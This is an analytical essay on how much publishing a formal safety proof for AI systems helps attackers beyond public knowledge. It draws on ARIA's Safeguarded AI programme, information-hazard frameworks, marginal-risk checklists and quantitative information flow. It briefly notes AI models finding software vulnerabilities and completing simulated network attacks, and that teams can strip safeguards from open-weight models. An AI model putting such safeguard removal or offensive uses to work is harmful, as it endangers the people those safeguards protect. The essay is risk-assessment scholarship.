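# Judging how much a published safety proof adds to what is already public

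## What a published safety proof contains

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers give a system a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour instead of relying on tests alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. The guarantee comes with a model of the relevant part of the world, a statement of what counts as harm, and a proof. Publishing these documents lets outsiders check the claim, but it may also help a reader who wants to cause the harm, even if every fact in them is already in a published paper on toxicology, virology or software exploits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined risks that arise from spreading true information as "information hazards", and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applied his definition to AI. Whether a release is worth its risk depends on how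 much it adds to what such a reader could already get.

### The parts of the guarantee

The world model is the mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is the mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof certificate, a checkable record showing that the system meets the specification within the world model. Write $S$ for the system, $W$ for the world model and $\varphi$ for the specification, and the certificate typically supports a claim of the form

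$$P_W(S \text{ violates } \varphi) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk that society will tolerate. An outright formal proof is the case $\delta = 0$.

The subscript marks this as a probability inside the model, so it applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system proven to meet its specification should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and there are 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. A certificate therefore needs an assumption list, which states the conditions that the proof takes for granted. Some of these conditions concern the world, and others concern the machinery of proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) includes among them a verifier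 that accepts only genuine proofs and definitions that capture what people mean by safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each would give. For world models, a black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and abstractions formally verified against the laws of physics rank highest. For verifiers, the highest-ranked option is a proof short enough for people to read and check. This makes disclosure awkward, because anyone else can also read a published document that an auditor can read. But a program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human understands, and a hostile reader would probably learn less from such a proof.

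### Where the work stands in 2026

The main funded programme is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59m. The 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings when backed by proofs, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check such proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director, explained that he had abandoned a planned machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18m meant for that strand into open-source tools and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less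 likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round on cyber-physical systems and is backing eight projects with £22m to produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

Software also has large proofs already. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals behind those projects, reports that the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, and the proof of CompCert, a compiler, took six. AI is reducing the labor required. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, which the call cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean, which are languages for writing machine-checked code.

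World models of physical and biological processes are much further behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a research direction and describes them as still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of systems, in which agents learn world models that they can also formally analyse. Some early results support this vision.

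### A screening system and a piece of software

The difference between the two kinds of proof affects almost every estimate of risk. In Example 4.7, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that screens orders for synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA made to a customer's design). Its safety specification is to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic substances and accept those with beneficial uses. Its world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". For each sequence, the system would verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want synthesis machines that will not operate without a proof of safety.

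Critics doubt that a world model of biology can be precise enough for such a proof, and their doubt is reasonable on present evidence. An attacker would probably learn little from a model too crude to support the guarantee, but a model precise enough to support it would be very sensitive to publish.

Verified software released with its threat model and assumption list is much closer to practice. A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do, and in software it forms part of the world model. One of ARIA's suggested targets is a control plane for networks built on WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted tunnels between devices. The control plane decides which devices may find and reach which others. Its specification requires that only authenticated, authorised devices can learn about or reach what policy permits, even as devices join, change keys and leave. The proof would assume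 that the tunnel protocol works and treat the issuing of identities as a trusted input. ARIA also excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels from the claim it hopes to prove.

### What a release exposes

A full release of either system could contain all of the following.

| Part | What it holds | How a reader could turn it to harm |
|---|---|---|
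| Boundary between safe and harmful | The safety specification and its thresholds | A reader could look for something harmful that falls just on the permitted side. |
| Predictive model | The world model | A reader could use the same predictions to seek out harm instead of avoiding it. |
| Assumptions | The assumption list, including the threat model's exclusions | An attacker could leave the proven part alone and work on what the proof takes for granted. |
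| Proof steps | The reasoning recorded in the certificate | A reader could see which few facts carry the conclusion and skip the rest of the literature. |
| Rejected designs | Candidates that failed, with the reasons | A reader could treat the failures as a list of things that do cause the harm. |
| Accompanying prose | Explanations, motivating cases and references | A newcomer could learn from it how the field fits together and what to look up next. |

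These are possibilities, and the support for them is uneven. On predictive models, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported a concern among biosecurity researchers that training AI on data linking viral genetics to real-world traits could lower the barrier to misuse. The concern is about datasets rather than proofs, and so far it is not a measured effect. If it is right, it also applies to the screening system's world model, which would encode much the same link.

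The worry about assumptions is better founded, since attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) accepts that publication can make an overlooked threat or a weak defence easier to find and exploit. It argues that these are real faults the developer should fix anyway, and that review before publication, or public comment after it, helps to find them. That seems right for the control plane, where the developer can ship a correction. It is less convincing for the screening system, because although the developer can close any gap in the screen that the release reveals, nobody can change the biology that the release also describes.

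Rejected designs are easy to overlook. The database that Ammann wants for AI-generated proofs would keep dead ends alongside the successful paths, and counterexamples alongside the models they relate to. This is sensible engineering, but it means that sensitive material may be on record by default, and someone has to decide whether to remove it. A discarded draft of the control plane, with a bug that never reached a user, is mostly harmless, but an example that got past an early version of the screen is more sensitive.

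### Baseline and marginal uplift

None of this yet says how much worse off the world would be, because the reader may have had most of it already. The baseline is what a given actor could find, work out or do without the document. Marginal uplift is the increase in that actor's chance of causing harm, or the fall in its cost, due to the document and measured from the baseline. For an actor $a$ and a document $d$, the uplift in probability is

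$$U(a,d) = P(\text{harm} \mid a \text{ with } d) - P(\text{harm} \mid a \text{ without } d),$$

and the saving in cost is the cost without the document minus the cost with it. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they summarise the AI Safety Levels of Anthropic, an AI developer. A model can stay in the second level despite giving dangerous instructions if these offer no significant improvement over "search engines or textbooks".

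The definition refers to a *given* actor because uplift varies between actors. Suppose, for illustration, that a document raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% and a specialist's from 10% to 12%. The novice's chance rises tenfold, but the specialist gains more in absolute terms, 2 percentage points against 0.09. If there are a thousand such novices for every specialist, however, the novices together account for more extra successes, an expected 0.9 against 0.02 for the specialist. A single figure for the document's uplift would hide these differences. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) also points out that attackers benefit from published research only as far as they can absorb and apply it.

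An attacker's baseline also rises as tools improve. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. A hint in a threat model may be worth less to an attacker who already has a tool like that. But the same tool could also get more out of a ten-thousand-line proof than a person would. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and an uplift estimate is hard to interpret unless it includes its date and the tools the attacker is assumed to have.

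A document can raise an actor above the baseline by stating new facts, by selecting and combining known facts, or by doing work that the reader would otherwise have to do. If the developers fit a world model to unpublished experiments, its parameters encode the results even if the prose never mentions them. Selection can help even when every fact is already public. If a proof about molecular structure relies on forty papers out of many thousands (again an illustrative number), it shows the reader which forty matter and how they fit together. An attacker studying the control plane would ordinarily have to work out what the software must never do, but the specification already lists this. Publishing the proof also saves the reader work, because a proof is usually much harder to find than to check.

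Developers who defend a release by saying "everything in it is public" have therefore addressed only whether it contains new facts. Even if a line-by-line search of the literature confirmed their claim, the release could still provide the other two kinds of help.

### Why publish at all

Outside scrutiny is one of the main reasons for wanting guaranteed safe AI, and it is the first benefit Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. Outside observers and regulators can audit a concrete safety specification and argue about it. They compare this with other safety-critical industries, where a developer must state every premise behind the claim that a system meets society's risk thresholds, and the regulator or the public can reject any of them. They also expect certificates to help parties who distrust one another, as mutual verification did for several nuclear treaties.

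ARIA has made the principle a condition of funding. Its cybersecurity teams keep ownership of the systems they build but must publish all specifications and proof artefacts, because ARIA holds that trust depends on third parties being able to inspect the claims and the evidence. There is also a technical reason to publish them. Ammann observes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those carefully.

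The case for openness is strongest for two rows of the table, the boundary and the assumptions. It also applies to the world model and the proof steps, to the extent that outsiders want to check the result themselves. It hardly applies to the rejected designs, and a developer could cut much of the explanatory prose without weakening the audit.

Cryptography might ease the conflict. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect such proofs to play a part in provably safe systems. Ammann thinks further work is needed on certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. Even if that work fully succeeds, hiding the proof steps won't protect a specification that is itself sensitive, and the public can't debate a specification it can't read. This may be the central problem for the screening system,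 though it hardly matters for the control plane.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have measured how much a published safety proof helps attackers beyond what is already public. The argument in *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* is qualitative. ARIA's programme comes closest to the right set-up for measuring it. In each eight-week cycle, teams build and verify for six weeks, and then a red team (specialists paid to attack the system) that has had full view of the development and verification spends a week trying to break the result. Its reports will show whether the systems hold up against well-informed attackers, but they won't show how much the documents helped, because the call doesn't provide for a second red team without that access for comparison. Adding one would be fairly cheap for a £20m call.

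Until someone runs it, the evidence has to come from comparable disclosures, such as published vulnerabilities and research that could be misused, and from trials that give only some participants a source of help.

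## Counterfactual models of what publication changes

To learn anything from other kinds of disclosure, an assessor first needs to know which quantities to look for. The uplift formula for a single actor extends to everyone who might misuse a document. Sort the potential attackers into classes, such as novices, skilled groups and expert groups, and let $N_c$ be the number in class $c$. The expected extra harm from publishing a document $d$ is then

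$$\Delta H(d)=\sum_c N_c\,\bigl[P_c(\text{success}\mid L,d)-P_c(\text{success}\mid L)\bigr]\,h_c.$$

Here $L$ is the existing literature and the rest of the actor's baseline, and $h_c$ is the average harm when an actor of that class succeeds. Both probabilities should allow for what defenders do, and if a document mainly improves defences, the difference can be negative. One of the two probabilities is always a guess, because once a document is public nobody can observe what attackers would have managed without it.

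*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of estimate for the misuse of AI. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. This version is more general because all three factors can change. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success does £10m of damage. The expected damage is £10m a year. If a document attracts another 50 attempts a year without making any of them more likely to succeed, it adds £5m a year, which the formula above leaves out because it holds $N_c$ fixed.

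They also split the chance of success into steps and multiply the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. This matters because a safety proof would help with some steps but not others. If an attack has three steps with chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 (again invented figures), it succeeds 0.25% of the time. A document that makes the first step certain only doubles the overall chance, while one that raises the last step to 0.1 multiplies it by ten. For someone trying to get past the screening system, the hardest step may well be laboratory work, which depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. A document about molecular structure would do little to provide that skill.

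### What makes the difference large or small

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, sets out the factors behind these probabilities. The most important factor on the attackers' side is counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker would get the same knowledge even if the document stayed unpublished. The attacker might discover it independently or hear it from another attacker. Somebody else might also publish the knowledge, but Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore that possibility, and the main dispute below is about their reasons.

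People often overstate counterfactual possession, meaning how likely attackers are to get the knowledge without the publication. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of worries about misuse, and two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to such arguments that many people can rebuild a model from a research paper, but far fewer could have come up with the paper's insights. They also object to considering only the most capable attackers, such as states, because many others have less talent and computing power. Both points apply to proofs. An attacker who could reconstruct the control plane's proof from its specification might never have thought of the specification.

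The other main factor is how well attackers can absorb and apply what they read. This depends partly on presentation, so the prose matters as well as the mathematics. It also depends on sufficiency, meaning how close the document comes to containing everything the attack needs, and on transferability, meaning how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack. Grover, a University of Washington model that could both write and detect fake news, illustrates transferability. When its makers first filtered Grover's articles through the detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. An attacker could likewise use a published specification for the screening system as a private filter, so the specification's transferability is high. Its sufficiency is probably low, because the attacker would still need materials,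 equipment and skill.

Defenders may gain from the same document, and the same questions apply to them. Announcing a problem they already know about adds nothing. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Software does well on all three. Developers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Mechanical locks do badly. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

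The control plane is close to the software case, although an attack on the hardware beneath it might not be. If the screening system's world model reveals something about how a pathogen causes disease, the defence might be a vaccine, and some viruses, such as HIV, don't have one.

### Who gains most

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most benefits actors in a "Goldilocks zone" between novice and expert, who can apply the knowledge but not discover it. An expert may already know what a document contains, and a novice may not be able to use it.

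The zone depends on the kind of knowledge published. It extends up to nearly all experts if only a few of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and down to people with hardly any skill if the release is a finished tool that anyone can run. One publication can have several zones, since an original insight helps strong researchers most and working code helps weaker ones. In a safety proof, the explanatory prose probably matters most near the bottom of the skill range, and an unusual world model near the top.

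A small calculation makes this concrete. Let $q$ be the chance that an actor would have the knowledge anyway, and $a$ the chance that an actor who wouldn't have it otherwise absorbs it from the document. Publication raises the chance of possession from $q$ to $q+(1-q)a$, so each actor gains $a(1-q)$. With invented figures:

| Class | Actors | Chance of absorbing, $a$ | Chance of having it anyway, $q$ | Extra capable actors |
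|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Skilled groups | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Expert groups | 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The skilled groups account for about four-fifths of the total of nearly five. A novice's chance of getting the knowledge anyway (10%) can be higher than the chance of learning it from the document (1%) because the two figures describe different people. Ten of the hundred novices might have a friend who explains it to them, and the 1% applies to the other ninety.

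The ranking depends heavily on the inputs. If an AI tutor raised the novices' chance of absorbing the document to 5%, they would add 4.5 capable actors and overtake the skilled groups. But the tutor might also help them find the knowledge without the document, and if that raised $q$ to 0.5, they would add 2.5. The ranking also counts capable actors rather than harm. The expert groups would matter as much as the skilled ones if each newly capable expert group did about 70 times as much expected damage as a newly capable skilled group, which is conceivable for some biological threats and unlikely for most software.

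The table also treats the classes as separate, but in practice they interact. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe four tiers of actor who might use an AI model that anyone can download, from ordinary users to teams with resources comparable to the developer's. They note that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to run. Similarly, a skilled group could write a simpler guide to a proof. If the guide raised the novices' chance of absorption tenfold, it would add 9 capable actors, more than all the classes in the original table combined.

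### Bringing knowledge forward

An estimate of the chance that an actor would have got the knowledge anyway is incomplete without a date. Publication sometimes gives knowledge to actors who would never have got it otherwise, but often it only gives it to them sooner. These two cases can look identical on the day of release and differ greatly over the following decade.

One way to compare them is to count the extra time for which attackers hold the knowledge. If an equivalent and equally readable document would appear after a delay $\tau$, and the assessor is looking ahead over a period $T$, the extra time is

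$$N\,a\,(1-q)\,\min(\tau,T).$$

If the four extra skilled groups in the table would otherwise never get the knowledge, publication adds 40 group-years of capability over ten years. If an equivalent paper would appear in 18 months, publication adds 6. If each capable group has a 1% chance per year of causing the harm, the expected number of extra events is 0.4 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

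This treats attacks as a steady flow. If each group will attack only once, and will certainly do so when it can, acceleration mostly moves the attack earlier. That may still matter, because with more time police might have caught the group or a better defence might have arrived.

The harm from publishing early therefore depends largely on what sets the timetable for defence. If defenders will start work only after publication, and the work takes two years, attackers have a two-year window whenever publication happens. Publishing early then does little damage and may even help, since attackers are likely to have weaker tools. But if new screening software is due next year regardless, publishing now gives attackers a window until it arrives, which waiting would avoid.

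For the control plane, the delay that matters is usually the time users need to install a correction, which the developer can estimate. For the screening system, $\tau$ is much harder to estimate, because no team has yet built a precise enough world model and there is no good basis for predicting when a second team would.

### When sharing helps defenders more

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) treat this kind of timing as a race. They ask when a government should release private information that terrorists could use. Three filters for such decisions come from a report on public map data by RAND, a research organisation. Shapiro and Siegel object that the report gave officials clear questions about the data's value to attackers, but none as clear about the downsides of secrecy.

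They begin with general information, data that people could analyse to find weaknesses nobody has noticed yet, as when the doctoral student Sean Gorman mapped America's fibre-optic network from public sources. Their model has a fixed number of targets, and each side knows only some of them. The government decides once, at the start, how much to release. Both sides then search in every period, and the more the government has released, the faster both find targets. The government defends what it finds. The terrorists hope to find a better target than the ones they have, but searching costs money and gives the government time to close gaps. The benefit of another period of searching stays constant while the drawbacks grow, so the terrorists eventually stop and attack the best target they have seen.

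The result depends on which side searches more efficiently. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much faster, searching may not be worthwhile for the terrorists, so they attack early and rarely hit anything valuable. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release is harmful. In between, release becomes more attractive as the government's advantage grows.

Shapiro and Siegel think this advantage is usually large, because a government can draw on universities, companies and independent analysts, while a small underground cell can do almost no research. Their best example is an American border system that identified visitors by their fingerprints. Outside researchers used published performance data for the fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could beat the system by degrading their prints, and that scanning more fingers from people with poor prints would largely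 solve the problem. The system's managers had not considered this trick, so they would not have known which experts to consult in private.

Two of the model's assumptions need care when it is applied to safety proofs. The first is that an attacker's analytical ability depends on the size and freedom of the group, which was reasonable in 2010 but is less so now that a small group can use AI agents for research. Defenders have these tools too, so their advantage may survive, but an assessor should check this for each case. The second is that finding a weakness lets the defender fix it, which is only partly true in biology. Even there, Shapiro and Siegel give an example that favours sharing, in which published disease genomes can speed up vaccine development and so free money that governments would have spent on stockpiling other medicines.

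Their second model covers target-specific information, which reveals a weakness that the government already knows about. Releasing it makes attackers more likely to learn of the weakness, but it can also lead to a better defence. In the simplest case there is one target. Let $k_0$ be the chance that attackers know of the weakness if the government stays silent, and $p_0$ the chance that an attack on it would succeed. Let $k_1$ and $p_1$ be the same chances after release. Leaving aside political costs and the public's right to know, release is better when

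$$k_1p_1<k_0p_0.$$

For example, suppose publication makes the weakness common knowledge, so that $k_1=1$, and cuts the chance of a successful attack from 0.5 to 0.3. If attackers had an 80% chance of already knowing, the product falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the government should publish. If they had a 10% chance, it rises from 0.05 to 0.30 and the government should not publish.

When there are many targets, defending one better can push attackers towards another that the government values more. Shapiro and Siegel therefore derive a threshold for each target, and the government publishes information about a target if the chance that attackers already know it exceeds that target's threshold. The thresholds are lower where sharing improves the defence more. Adding a defence budget strengthens the case for release, because information that makes one site cheaper to protect frees resources for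 the others. This version assumes that spending on a site doesn't reveal its weakness to attackers.

They suggest two rough tests of what attackers already know, which are asking whether the weakness is easy to observe and running a directed internet search. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals through a city, but finding a blind spot in an airport's explosives detector would take real research. The control plane's assumption list would include both obvious and hard-to-find weaknesses. No competent attacker will be surprised that the proof excludes social engineering. A particular hardware fault that breaks one of the assumptions might be new to them, and the developer should normally fix it, or give users time to, before naming it.

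Both models assume a government that cares only about the public's welfare. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials and industry staff, and 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. Developers of safety proofs could expect similar blame, which would push them towards more secrecy than the models recommend. But a developer who wants funding or customers gains from publishing and doesn't bear most of the harm, so it could publish too much or too little.

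### The marginal-risk framework and its later uses

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a checklist. They were concerned with AI models whose weights (the learned parameters) are widely available, and asked what such a model adds to the risk from existing technology. An assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
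2. Describe the risk that already exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Give the evidence that the release adds risk beyond this.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with help from the release itself.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps transfer easily to a proof. For the control plane, an assessor might start with a criminal group that wants to join a company's private network, then look at how often such groups already get in and what stops them, and only then ask what the assumption list adds. Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines, such as a more restricted release. A restricted-release baseline is useful here because a developer can usually show the full documents to a few auditors, and comparing publication with that option isolates the effect of letting everyone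 else see them.

In 2024, they reviewed seven studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six, adding that this didn't make the studies wrong. In their own preliminary analyses, they found a low marginal risk from using open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically, and a considerable one from using them to make sexual images of real people without consent. The finding on software vulnerabilities assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance with attackers wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had reported that two AI models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, one succeeding in two of ten attempts and the other in six of ten. No model had managed this before that year. Neither model was open and the network was a test range, so the result doesn't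 directly refute the earlier finding, but it does show how soon such assessments need repeating.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the comparison in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and compared each with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They calculated risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time added risk. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so the Goldilocks zone may not sit at the same skill level for every attack. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of the scenarios, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the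 number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The size of the baseline also matters. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 0.2% increase on $500 billion is $1 billion, so a release can do serious harm even when the percentage increase looks negligible. Their other inputs are mostly their own working assumptions. In biology, they found the evidence too thin to set any numerical threshold, so an estimate is hardest to defend for the screening system, where it would be most valuable.

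Companies differ in whether their risk thresholds specify a counterfactual. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk specifies one, a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two thresholds don't. Tse and colleagues recommend marginal-risk comparisons but say that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against a baseline. They also say that a comparison made at release can go out of date, and they want developers to test again after any material change.

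Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the framework also gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

### Whose effect to count

All these methods compare a release with what already exists. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this comparison when attackers could discover the knowledge themselves. But they think researchers should disregard two common defences of publication: that another group will soon publish the same thing, and that the work adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

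Suppose ten teams have the same dangerous result. Each expects the other nine to publish, concludes that its own paper will make no difference, and publishes. Each team has correctly estimated its own effect as zero, but together they have released a result that would have stayed private if none of them had published.

The argument for counting only one's own effect is that a developer controls only its own document. If the facts are already in print, withholding a proof that repeats them protects nobody and deprives auditors of a proof they need. One developer's restraint doesn't create a rule for the others, and a developer that acts as though it did could give up the benefits of openness without gaining any security. Both of the other frameworks tend to support this view. Kapoor and colleagues say that a model which repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and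 Shapiro and Siegel treat an attacker's likely prior knowledge as a reason to release.

Shevlane and Dafoe's position is also somewhat inconsistent. They would count independent discovery, and an attacker who finds a fact in a library has in a sense discovered it independently. Yet they would not let the researcher mention that the same book exists.

It seems better to separate the two defences. No decision can change what is already in the literature, and an estimate that ignores it will be wrong. Whether others will publish in future may depend on the norms of the field, which each decision helps to form. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody else will publish regardless of what this developer does. Withholding then has a 10% chance of keeping the knowledge private. If a shared norm would cut the chance that somebody else publishes to 30%, adopting the norm has a 70% chance of keeping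 the knowledge private. What matters most is therefore how much the developer's choice, or a rule it could help to bring about, would change what others do. For a lone developer the answer may be very little, but a funder or a journal decides for many teams at once. ARIA's publication requirement is a rule of this kind, so the question about the whole field is a practical one for ARIA.

Comparing each document with the existing literature still leaves a serious problem, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a policy clears any document that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to a skilled group's chance of success. If the chance starts at 2% and developers publish 25 documents over some years that each add 0.15 points, every document passes and the chance rises to 5.75%, nearly three times where it began. Every assessment was correct, because each published document became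 part of the baseline for the next.

Tse and colleagues warn of the same effect in successive releases of AI models, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Their own scheme is still partly open to the problem, because it matches the intensity of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A capability that gets the most intensive testing when it is new may get only a light check once those models have improved, even if it is no less dangerous. Competition makes the drift worse because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, when one company adopts a weaker trigger for safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it.

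A partial remedy is to measure each document twice, against today's literature and against the literature as it stood on a fixed earlier date. The first comparison measures the document's own effect and is the right one for deciding whether to withhold it. The second measures the cumulative change, which can show that the policy needs to be stricter. Using the fixed date alone would be unfair because it would attribute the effects of the previous 25 documents to the 26th. Somebody would also have to keep the running total, which no single developer is in a position to do.

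Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest assessing a line of research instead of a single paper. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had said its text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation, but later models soon began to remove that limitation. The advice fits the screening system well. A first world model of biology, too crude to support any guarantee, would probably pass a test of marginal uplift easily. But its developers would intend to improve it until it was precise, so before publishing the first version they should decide whether they would be willing to publish the precise one.

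## Measuring disclosure with quantitative information flow

The models in the last section take an attacker's chance of success as an input, which an assessor often has to guess. Quantitative information flow can help with that estimate by calculating how much a disclosure improves somebody's best guess. Computer scientists developed the theory for systems that handle confidential data and cannot avoid leaking some of it. For example, a statistical database is useless unless it reveals something about its entries. The textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) explains how to measure such a leak and decide whether it is small enough to tolerate. Applying the theory to a published safety proof requires some adaptation, and all the figures for proofs below are invented.

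### From a guess to a number of bits

The calculation starts with a secret $X$, something the attacker doesn't know, such as which of many candidate designs has a dangerous property. The attacker's prior gives each possible value $x$ a probability $\pi_x$. The disclosure is a channel, a table whose entry $C_{x,y}$ is the probability that the attacker sees output $y$ when the secret is $x$. For a publication, the outputs are all the documents the developer might have published, depending on the value of $X$. If $X$ alone determines the document, every entry is 0 or 1.

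The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed the basic measure in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), part of which appears in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides. He defines the vulnerability of a secret as the chance that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. Before the disclosure, the attacker's best guess is the most probable value, so the vulnerability is $V(\pi)=\max_x \pi_x$. After seeing an output, the attacker updates the probabilities and again picks the most probable value. Averaged over all the outputs, the chance of being right is

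$$V(\pi,C)=\sum_y \max_x \pi_x C_{x,y}.$$

Leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,C)=\log_2\frac{V(\pi,C)}{V(\pi)}.$$

One bit of leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess, and three bits multiply it by eight. If all values of the secret are equally likely and the output involves no randomness, the leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

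Earlier researchers had mostly used Shannon's mutual information, which measures the average reduction in uncertainty. Smith shows why this can mislead. For example, two programs might handle a secret number between 0 and 65,535. The first reveals the number in full if it is divisible by eight and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last three binary digits. Shannon's measure gives about 2.2 bits for the first program and 3 for the second, so the second appears to leak more. But someone who sees the first program's output can name the secret about one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second. Smith's measure, min-entropy leakage, gives about 13 bits for the first and 3 for the second. It is the better measure for a publisher whose main worry is that an attacker will find the secret.

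### Starting from the literature

An attacker who reads a new document has usually read others, so the prior should already include them. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidates and the published literature rules out all but 64. A developer then publishes a safety specification that would leave 128 candidates on its own. If the specification is independent of the literature, it keeps one candidate in eight from any group, so it cuts the 64 to 8. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1/64 to 1/8, and the document adds 3 bits:

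$$\log_2\frac{V(X\mid\text{literature and document})}{V(X\mid\text{literature})}=\log_2\frac{1/8}{1/64}=3.$$

An assessor who started from the full 1,024 would attribute 7 bits to the document, although the literature had already supplied 4 of them. The amount the document adds also depends on whether its information is independent of the literature's. If all 64 candidates were among the specification's 128, the document would add nothing, even though it would look just as informative when read alone.

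A count of bits also hides how much difference the document makes. The same 3 bits are worth very different amounts to readers who start from different places:

| Candidates left by what the reader already knows | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 12.5% | 10.9 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 100% | 87.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

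The reader who was nearly there gains most, which is the Goldilocks zone of Shevlane and Dafoe in another form.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, give a more extreme case. A disclosure that raises an attacker's chance from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-700}$ leaks 300 bits but makes no practical difference. They therefore define additive leakage as the difference $V(\pi,C)-V(\pi)$ instead of the ratio. If the attacker needs only a correct guess, this equals the marginal uplift $U(a,d)$ defined at the start.

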